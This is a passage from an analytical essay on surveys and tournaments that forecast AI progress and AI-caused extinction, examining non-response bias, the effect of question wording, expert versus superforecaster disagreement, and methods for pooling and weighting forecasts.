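The later surveys had a clearer sampling frame. For the first, in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both rounds. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey went to researchers who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal.

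| Survey | Whose authors | Contacted | Replied | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2022 number contacted follows from the replies and the response rate. The 2023 number excludes addresses that did not work.)

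Respondents estimated when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The researchers turned each person's answers into a curve showing the probability that such machines would exist by each year. They then averaged the curves and reported the year when the average reached 50%. News reports often wrongly describe the published dates as the median respondent's answers.

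The 2016 and 2023 invitations were vague about the survey's content to give people with strong views less reason to reply. In 2023, the survey team first offered $50 to one random group of authors and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. Even so, fewer than half of the authors contacted replied in any year, so the worst-case bounds in the previous section place no limit on the median forecast of everyone contacted.

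To check for non-response bias, the researchers collected public information about random samples of non-respondents. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents (2,741 against 4,528 on average) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Women were 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Neither citations nor seniority was related to when respondents expected human-level AI, so those two imbalances probably had little effect on the aggregate forecasts.

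In 2023, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Grace and colleagues found that most such traits had no significant association with the forecasts. They also asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the timing of human-level AI, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal". This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it would be stronger with the same figure for non-respondents, which could be several times lower.

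### Where the respondents had studied

The region where respondents earned their undergraduate degrees did predict their forecasts. In 2016, the averaged curve reached 50% after 30 years for respondents with degrees from Asia and after 74 years for those with degrees from North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

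Grace and colleagues used the place of undergraduate study as a proxy for where respondents came from, and many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere. The gap remained in a regression that controlled for seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question. North Americans' predicted dates were about 2.9 times as far away as Asians', and Europeans' were about 1.7 times as far away as Asians'.

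The researchers did not identify a cause, and a general enthusiasm for technology among Asian respondents would not explain all the answers. Asian and North American respondents both expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. For retail salespeople, Asian respondents estimated 10 years and North Americans 20. For the job of AI researcher, Europeans gave the shortest estimate, 80 years, followed by Asians at 109 and North Americans at 124.

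The share of each region in the survey therefore affects the overall date. To estimate by how much, suppose that each region's averaged curve has the form

F(t) = 1 / (1 + (m/t)^k)

where F(t) is the probability of human-level AI within t years, and m is the region's 50% date. Setting k to 1.365 puts the 10% date at one-fifth of the 50% date, as in the overall forecast, where the two were 9 and 45 years. The published dates give m for Asia and North America. For Europe, the regression suggests about 50 years, and for the few respondents from the Middle East and elsewhere, about 24. Weighting the regions' curves by their shares and finding where the total reaches 50% gives these results:

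| Regional mix | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Respondents' actual mix | 44 |
| Non-respondents' mix | 42 |
| Half from Asia, the rest in proportion | 40 |
| Half from North America, the rest in proportion | 52 |
| Asia only | 30 |
| North America only | 74 |

The first row is close to the published 45 years, so the approximation seems good enough for this purpose. People from Asia were 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents, so regional differences in who replied moved the date by only a year or two. Surveying conferences that attract a different mix of people could move it much more.

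Grace and colleagues found that in 2022 and 2023, respondents from Asia also expected human-level AI significantly sooner than North Americans did. The gap was 11 years in 2023, smaller than the 44 years in 2016 partly because the 2023 figure compares people from Asia with everyone else, including Europeans, and partly because all the dates had moved closer. About 39% of respondents who gave a region had studied in Asia, so the overall figure of 24 years implies roughly 18 years for them and 29 for the others. Under the same assumptions as the table, the 2016 figures would have been 30 and 54. The others' date was 1.8 times as far away as the Asian date in 2016 and 1.6 times in 2023, so the gap hardly changed in proportion.

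The lower response rate in Asia in 2023 had little effect on the overall date. Correcting for it would raise the Asian share of respondents from 39% to about 46% and bring that date forward by less than a year.

### The same conferences in different years

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey added four venues, so the second change could in principle have come from the new respondents.

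Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, with those who had published only at the added venues. The two groups' dates for all tasks differed by a quarter of a year. Their dates for all occupations differed by 6.3 years, which could have shifted the combined date by two or three years, but that date moved by 48 years. Both changes therefore remain when only the original conferences are compared.

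A change in the regional mix cannot explain all of the 13 years either. The 2023 respondents from outside Asia gave a date of roughly 2052, which is eight years earlier than the 2022 figure even if nobody from Asia answered in 2022.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys recruited authors from the same conferences, but the number of authors had grown more than fivefold. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 people, while the half-sample in 2022 implies a total of about 8,700. Most of the authors in 2022 must have been new since 2016, so the one-year change in the aggregate forecast could hide larger movements in opposite directions. For example, researchers who stayed in the field might have moved their forecasts earlier while more cautious people joined it. Changes in who took part are less likely to distort a comparison of 2022 with 2023, because those surveys were only 14 months apart and had similar response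 rates. Even then, only a survey that returns to the same people can show whether individuals changed their minds.

AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents put the 50% date at 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. A different regional mix is unlikely to explain the change, because if views within each region had stayed as they were in 2023, about nine-tenths of the respondents would have had to come from Asia to produce that date. A change in respondents' other traits, such as interest in the subject, would be harder to rule out.

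### Wording as a yardstick

The surveys also show how much a forecast can change with the question, even within the same pool of respondents. Some respondents, chosen at random, were asked when machines could do all tasks, and others when machines could do all occupations, under a nearly identical definition. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It was 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

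The reason is unclear, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several possibilities in their preprint of the 2023 results. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made people think of obstacles. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they were asked about "occupations". Or they may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when the machines would be feasible.

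A smaller change in the form of the question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers to both. In 2023, answers to the first version put the 50% date at 2040, and answers to the second put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

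The table compares these effects with differences between groups of respondents in the 2023 survey. The regional figures are the rough estimates above.

| Comparison | Earlier date (years) | Later date (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all occupations | 24 | 93 | 69 |
| Asked for years and asked for probabilities | 17 | 34 | 17 |
| Studied in Asia and studied elsewhere | 18 | 29 | 11 |
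| Original conferences and added venues | 24 | 24 | 0.25 |

Wording mattered more than any difference between respondents shown in the table. In 2016, even the gap between North Americans and Asians was 44 years, compared with 77 years between the question about tasks and the question about occupations. Under the assumptions used earlier for the regional mix, replacing every North American respondent with someone from Asia would have moved the overall date by only about ten years. The form of the question mattered much less that year than whether respondents came from Asia or North America. In the regression, people who named years gave dates about 29% closer than people who gave probabilities.

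These results support the suspicion that wording contributed to the gap between the EEAI survey and LEAP on rapid AI progress. The five-year fall reported for December 2024 is less than a third of the gap between the two forms of the question in 2023, so it is weak evidence that researchers' views changed unless AI Impacts kept the same balance between the two forms.

However, the wording of a question does not always matter more than who answers it. In 2023, the researchers also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, using three versions of the question. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the organisers put an adapted version to their audience. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The organisers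 had changed the question slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

The groups in the table above had all published at similar venues, so they provide little evidence of how results would differ if a survey drew on a different profession or on people with a special interest in the subject.

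### Whether AI researchers are selected for optimism

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers could give a misleading prediction if people who are optimistic about the field's potential are more likely to enter it. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limitations of expert surveys, citing AI Impacts for the concern that such optimists may be overrepresented. Optimists here are people who expect fast progress, even if they also expect it to end badly.

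Suppose half of all computer science students expect human-level AI in 20 years and half expect it in 60, and the first group is three times as likely to become AI researchers. Three-quarters of AI researchers will then expect it in 20 years, and the average forecast among AI researchers will be 30 years, compared with 40 among the students. This bias matters for predicting what will happen, but not for describing what AI researchers believe. A response rate of 100% would not remove it, because it arises before anyone draws up a list of people to invite. Raking would not remove it either if the target totals describe AI researchers.

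Differences between parts of the field give the claim some support. The AGI conferences attracted people committed to building general AI, and the median date these attendees gave was eight to ten years earlier than those of Müller and Bostrom's other groups. Researchers at leading AI companies also seem to expect more from AI than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and academia in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth, but the sample was too small to measure any difference between the two groups.

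Someone at a leading company may also expect faster progress because they have seen unreleased systems or because their colleagues expect it. A survey at a single point in time cannot show whether people joined because they were optimistic or became optimistic after joining.

Other comparisons count against a large effect. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh with an almost identical question, in which the median date was 2065 for robotics researchers and 2061 for AI experts. The machine learning authors' median was 2057, only four to eight years earlier. All three groups had chosen careers close to AI, so a comparison with economists is more informative. In LEAP's February 2026 survey, the median computer scientist gave rapid AI progress a 15% chance, and the median economist gave it 20%.

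If pessimists tended to leave the field, the researchers who had stayed longest should be the most optimistic. The 2016 and 2023 surveys found no significant relationship between researchers' time in the field and the date they forecast for human-level AI. This is weak evidence against pessimists leaving, because researchers could also become more cautious with experience, which would offset the effect of the departures.

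If forecasters are too optimistic about progress, events should also arrive later than they predicted, but in mathematics the opposite seems to have happened. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, within about 34 years. As Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. The Olympiad is for school students and only 45 people answered the Putnam question, so this one case can't settle whether researchers are too optimistic in general. It does show that choosing a career in AI doesn't reliably make people forecast progress too early.

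In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of AI gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that this difference could arise because studying AI makes researchers more worried or because worried researchers are more likely to study it. One of their tables shows a far larger contrast on a related question, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. This larger contrast is best disregarded, because another table puts both groups' medians for that outcome at 5%, and a group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%.

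A survey could separate selection from learning by starting before people choose a career. Researchers could ask several thousand first-year computer science students for their forecasts, then survey them again five or six years later and find out which of them had gone into AI. If the future AI researchers had already forecast earlier dates as students, selection would explain part of any later difference from their classmates. If both groups had started with the same dates, the difference must have developed afterwards. Comparing the two surveys would show how much each process contributed, provided that most of the original students replied to the second.

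## Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A quicker way to look for the effect of choosing a career in AI is to compare the forecasts of AI specialists with those of forecasters who did not choose one, and let the two groups argue. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Although the tournament offered prizes for persuading others, the two groups' forecasts of AI's long-run effects on growth were at least as far apart at the end as at the start.

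### Who took part

To find experts, the researchers contacted university departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a discussion site for effective altruists and asked applicants to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements, and the researchers offered places to those with the most expertise.

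Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. Another 12 worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate change and 15 on long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

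The superforecasters had earned their record mostly on fairly short-term geopolitical and economic questions. A few participants complained afterwards that the selection had been loose, including one who believed the researchers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one.

### Rewards for understanding the other side

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The researchers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

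Many of the 59 questions will not have answers for decades, so the researchers could not reward participants for being right about them. Instead, they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. To predict the other group well, a participant would ideally have to understand its best arguments. The researchers also gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast better.

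In practice, reciprocal scoring also rewards people for knowing their own group. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but Hadshar, in a summary written with the Institute, attributes this to superforecasters being better at predicting each other's forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting with each other for years, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they understood AI risk better.

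About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' share of active participants fell from 47% to about 35%. The published forecasts of AI-caused extinction include answers from 88 superforecasters, so they must include some from people who left early. Anyone who left before the teams merged had no chance to hear the other group's case, so including their forecasts makes the discussions look slightly less persuasive than they were.

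### Forecasts that stayed apart

Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, roughly five times its usual pace. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports the medians before and after the debates. The table also shows the final medians for extinction caused by AI, which the researchers defined to include the world's population falling below 5,000.

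| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15% before 2100, at the start | 5% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 2.5% | 25% |
| AI-caused extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI-caused extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median on growth went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

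The exact percentages are not very reliable. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070, higher than the tournament's figure of 2.5% by 2100. The researchers also asked the general public about human extinction in two ways. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but about a million times lower when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Ezra Karger, who led the study, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. But experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same format, so the format alone probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

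### How the quota sets a combined figure

Suppose the organisers had wanted to combine the AI experts' and superforecasters' answers into one figure for the chance of explosive growth. To illustrate how strongly the quota would affect that figure, we can assume that the middle half of the AI experts' answers lay between 10% and 50%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' between 0.8% and 7.1%. These ranges are invented, but they fit the published medians. They assume that each group's answers follow a bell curve in log odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and that the odds at each group's upper quartile are three times the odds at its median.

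If AI experts make up a share s of the panel, the pooled median is the value x, in log odds, that solves

(1 − s) Φ((x − a)/σ) + s Φ((x − b)/σ) = ½

Here a and b are the log odds of the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians, σ is the standard deviation within each group (1.63), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The pooled mean combines group means of about 6% for superforecasters and 32% for AI experts. A few high answers pull these means above the medians. The last column applies the same standard deviation to AI-caused extinction.

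| AI experts' share | Growth above 15%, mean | Growth above 15%, median | Extinction by 2100, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 14% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 19% | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 29% | 21.5% | 2.5% |

The pooled median for growth rises sevenfold from the first row to the last, and the mean more than triples, even though no individual forecast changes. Real answers about extinction varied far more than those in the table, but a wider spread would change the last column only a little.

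Pooling the tournament's 32 AI experts and 89 superforecasters would give a median growth forecast of 4.4%. The same method gives 7.6% for forecasts made before the debates, when the superforecasters' median was still 5%. Months of argument lowered the combined figure by about three points. Admitting equal numbers of AI experts and superforecasters would have raised it by four points. If the AI experts dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, and the organisers counted only people who stayed, the pooled median would be 3.6%.

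A forecast that combined the groups would depend mostly on the number of AI experts in the tournament (32), which had nothing to do with the world economy, and on the choice between a mean and a median. The gap between the groups is more reliable. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval reflecting chance in who took part is about 14% to 40% for the AI experts' median and 1.7% to 3.8% for the superforecasters'.

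### Other specialists, and ties to effective altruism

The gap also appeared outside AI. Nuclear experts gave a median probability of 0.55% for extinction caused by nuclear weapons by 2100, compared with 0.074% among superforecasters. That ratio of about seven is close to the ratio of eight between AI experts and superforecasters on AI, but it is imprecise because there were only about a dozen nuclear experts. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% among all experts and 1% among superforecasters.

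The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the widest disagreement was about AI, and that people who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for others. A general tendency to take extinction seriously would explain this correlation better than specialist knowledge would, since few people know a lot about both AI and nuclear war.

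Ties to effective altruism could be a source of that tendency. A direct test would compare meetup attendees with non-attendees inside each group. Even without individual answers, the two attendance rates limit how much the ties could explain. Suppose that attending a meetup goes with odds of extinction k times as high, in both groups. Attendance was 33 percentage points higher among experts, so this difference in group mix multiplies their typical odds by

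k^0.33

The odds at 6% are 6.3 times the odds at 1%. If k were 10, attendance would account for a factor of 2.1, or about 40% of the gap on the log scale. Attendance would account for the whole gap only if k were about 270.

Community ties could therefore explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. But attendance is a crude measure of those ties. An expert who has never been to a meetup may have read the same books and worked with the same people as one who has, so this calculation may understate the community's influence.

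### Two more months of argument

Perhaps the groups failed to converge because they barely engaged with each other. One superforecaster complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions, of which the organisers had asked everyone to cover at least 15. Another participant recalled that people were tired by the time the teams merged, and that nobody had to post in the joint discussions.

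The Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 22 participants were generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a study of the limits of this method.

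The result makes shallow engagement an unlikely explanation for the disagreement among these 22 people. It is weaker evidence about typical XPT participants, because the Institute chose people with opposed views, who may also have held them more firmly than most. Choosing people this way also makes the lack of convergence more striking. Some people give an extreme answer partly by accident, and when asked again they tend to give one nearer the middle, even if no one has persuaded them. The lack of convergence suggests that the original disagreement contained little of this noise.

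### Why the gap lasted

Asterisk Magazine's article attributes the stalemate to what people believed before they considered AI at all. Its author, who is sceptical of explosive growth and has debated it for years, argues that a lifetime of evidence shapes these starting beliefs, and that almost none of it concerns AI. Bayes' rule shows how such beliefs can survive a fair hearing of the evidence:

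new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

At the end of the tournament, the AI experts' forecast of explosive growth was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the superforecasters' was 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39. Suppose both groups then accepted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as probable if explosive growth will happen as if it won't. Their forecasts would rise to 40% and 4.9%. The gap would grow from 22.5 to 35 percentage points, and the AI experts' odds would still be 13 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to reach 25%.

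The groups also seem to have interpreted the arguments differently, so starting beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. The superforecasters' odds of explosive growth roughly halved during the tournament. If the AI experts had responded to the debates in the same way, their median would have fallen from 25% to about 14%, but it did not change.

In a survey after the tournament, the researchers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap systems that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such systems existed. The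 comparison includes fewer than 25 AI experts, and the survey defined extinction slightly differently from the tournament.

The teams' written arguments fit this reading. Many who gave low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team pointed out that about ten thousand people, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction, belong to tribes with no outside contact. Others replied that an AI system could create or release a new pathogen. Knowing how language models work does little to settle whether AI could kill almost everyone, and people may decide based on their general sense of how fragile civilisation is.

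Asterisk Magazine also argues that both sides' arguments are weak, and gives an economic model by Jones and Tonetti (2026) as an example. In that model, growth explodes under some assumptions about AI and continues as usual under others, so readers on either side can keep their view by picking the assumptions they already find plausible. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar case about extinction. It examines three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic (induction from past cases, deduction from theory and subjective judgement) and finds that none justifies the published probabilities.

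The two groups' failure to converge is only limited evidence that the arguments are weak, because stubborn people would ignore strong arguments too. Asterisk Magazine concedes that calling the arguments weak is close to circular if a strong argument just means one that changes minds. A fairer test would be to give both sides' best arguments to people with no settled view and measure how much their views changed.

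Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favor the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, even though the scoring rewarded accurate predictions of those forecasts. Participants who had carefully weighed the other side's case should have made smaller errors.

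Unequal knowledge of AI is another possible cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. If learning these concepts makes people worry, superforecasters who knew more might have given higher estimates. But, as in the 2023 survey of machine learning authors, people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about the subject. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, which supports the knowledge explanation. However, participants in the adversarial collaboration studied the other side's arguments for up to 80 hours without coming closer to agreement, which counts against it. Extinction also depends on weapons, disease and how governments respond, and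 an AI researcher may know less about these subjects than a practised geopolitical forecaster.

Self-selection could have produced the gap between experts and superforecasters before anyone joined the tournament. People who already find extinction plausible are more likely to work on it and to answer an advertisement asking for their views on it. Forecasting tournaments were a familiar hobby for superforecasters, but spending months in one was odd for most experts, so those who accepted may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Their high drop-out rate suggests that many had second thoughts.

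The surveys of machine learning authors are the best evidence against self-selection as the main cause. Despite Grace and colleagues' vague invitation, their 2023 respondents gave medians of 5% or 10% for human extinction or similar disempowerment. The XPT's AI experts gave 3% for extinction alone. The figures are not directly comparable, because disempowerment is broader than extinction and not all of the questions had a deadline of 2100, but there is no sign in them that the XPT attracted unusually worried AI researchers.

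These explanations are compatible, because self-selection can determine the beliefs each group starts with, and weak or contested evidence can then fail to change them. Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from who volunteers by choosing AI specialists at random from conference authors and paying enough that most accept. If these specialists also started out giving explosive growth a 25% chance, the gap would have to come from their training or their reasons for entering the field.

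### When to keep the groups apart

Pooling is reasonable when the groups' forecasts are close, as they mostly were among the professions in LEAP, because each group's share of the pool then hardly affects the result. It is also reasonable when an organiser has grounds for particular weights, such as each group's share of a defined population or its record of accuracy. The XPT had neither of these grounds. Its participants were volunteers, and its resolved questions gave little guidance because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

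A combined figure can also hide a disagreement that matters for a decision. Suppose a government would prepare for explosive growth only if its probability exceeded 10%. With the invented spreads above, the pooled median passes 10% once AI experts make up more than 56% of the panel, while the pooled mean passes it once they make up 14%. The organisers would then determine the policy by choosing the quota of experts and whether to use the median or the mean. If they reported the forecasts of 2.5% and 25% separately, the government would see that it must decide which group to trast or choose a plan that is acceptable under both.

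Some decisions do not require that choice. The researchers asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide money and researchers among different threats. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on every question but one. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world where no one was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups would have put AI first for a funder with an extra $10,000 to spend or 100 new researchers to place, even though their probabilities of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

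## Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy

A government deciding which of two groups to trust could compare how often each has been right. A panel's organiser can compare individuals in the same way, then invite only people with good records or give their answers more weight. For a panel meant to predict, past accuracy is a better basis for a person's weight than the number of colleagues who happened to accept an invitation. For forecasts of AI's effects, the value of past accuracy depends on how far accuracy over two or three years carries over to questions about 2050.

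### Three ways to use a record

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for experts who have no record yet. Along with the real questions, each expert answers about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each one, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. With s for the share that fell in each range, p for the share that should have, and n for the number of questions, Cooke calculates

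2n Σ s ln(s/p)

and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. That probability is the calibration score. Suppose that with ten questions, one expert has four answers in each middle range and one at each end. The score is about 0.83. Another has three in each middle range and two at each end, and scores about 0.10. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody gains by giving uselessly wide ones, and gives no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would count eight times as much as the second because of two answers out of ten.

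In 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed a simpler rule of ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the forecasts of the top five or so with equal weights. The best single forecaster may just have been lucky, and the whole crowd includes many poor forecasters, so a small group is a compromise. Across 90 data sets, they found that the small group was slightly more accurate than the whole crowd.

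In 2015, Budescu and Chen measured how much each person improved the crowd's average forecast. They scored the average on past questions with and without that person, kept only the people who had improved it, and weighted them by the size of the improvement. This method can give a high weight to someone with a poor individual record.

### Why a less accurate forecaster can help

Write f for each person's forecast, f̄ for the average forecast and y for the outcome. Each person's error is the sum of two parts:

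f − y = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term disappears, because the deviations from the average add up to zero, and what remains can be rearranged as

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f − y)² − average of (f − f̄)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. An organiser can therefore reduce this error by finding more accurate people or people whose forecasts differ more from each other.

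For example, suppose an AI system will score 50% on a test, and three forecasters predict 40%, 42% and 44%. Their average is 42%, so its squared error is 64. A fourth forecaster predicts 62%, which is further from the actual score than any of the other three predictions.

| Crowd | Average forecast | Average individual squared error | Variance of forecasts | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
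| First three | 42% | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |
| All four | 47% | 86 | 77 | 9 |

Adding the newcomer makes the crowd's forecast much more accurate, even though it lowers the average accuracy of the individual forecasters. Any forecast between 42% and 106% would have improved the crowd's forecast, because the other three were all too low.

A panel of the three most accurate people would have excluded the fourth. Budescu and Chen's method would have given the fourth person all the weight, because removing any of the other three, even the most accurate, who predicted 44%, makes the average more accurate. Setting weights this way makes no sense with a single question, so the method needs enough past questions for such accidents to average out.

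### The best few against the whole crowd

An employee of Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish forecasts, tested choosing forecasters by their track record on 1,033 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters. For each question, he ranked the forecasters by their record before the question opened and took the median forecast of the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

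The few forecasters with the best records were never clearly more accurate than the whole crowd, and were less accurate on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters. The top five were less accurate than everyone else combined. Removing the forecasters with the worst records also made the crowd slightly less accurate. Metaculus's formula did best in most comparisons. It includes everyone but gives more weight to people with better records, and it moves the result closer to 0 or 1.

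The correlation between people's errors helps to explain this. If N forecasters each have an expected squared error of σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the average of their forecasts has an expected squared error of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, five people must each have a squared error at least 16% lower than that of a typical member of a crowd of 200 for their average forecast to be as accurate as the crowd's. If the correlation is 0.1, their squared errors must be at least 63% lower, because averaging over more people reduces error much more when their errors are less correlated.

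The test was somewhat unfair to the small groups. It scored forecasts for as long as each question was open, and a crowd of 200 usually includes people who have just read the news, whereas five good forecasters may not have updated their forecasts for weeks. The top five might do better in a survey that everyone answers in the same month.

### How the XPT's forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its first comparison of the XPT's forecasts with events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by then. (This count apparently treats each date in the 59 original questions as a separate question.)

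Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate in the tournament. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, over five times the gain from choosing the most accurate group over the least accurate. Even so, the combined forecasts did not beat simply extending the current trend.

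The groups nearly tied but made opposite errors. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. The first three are tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
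| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

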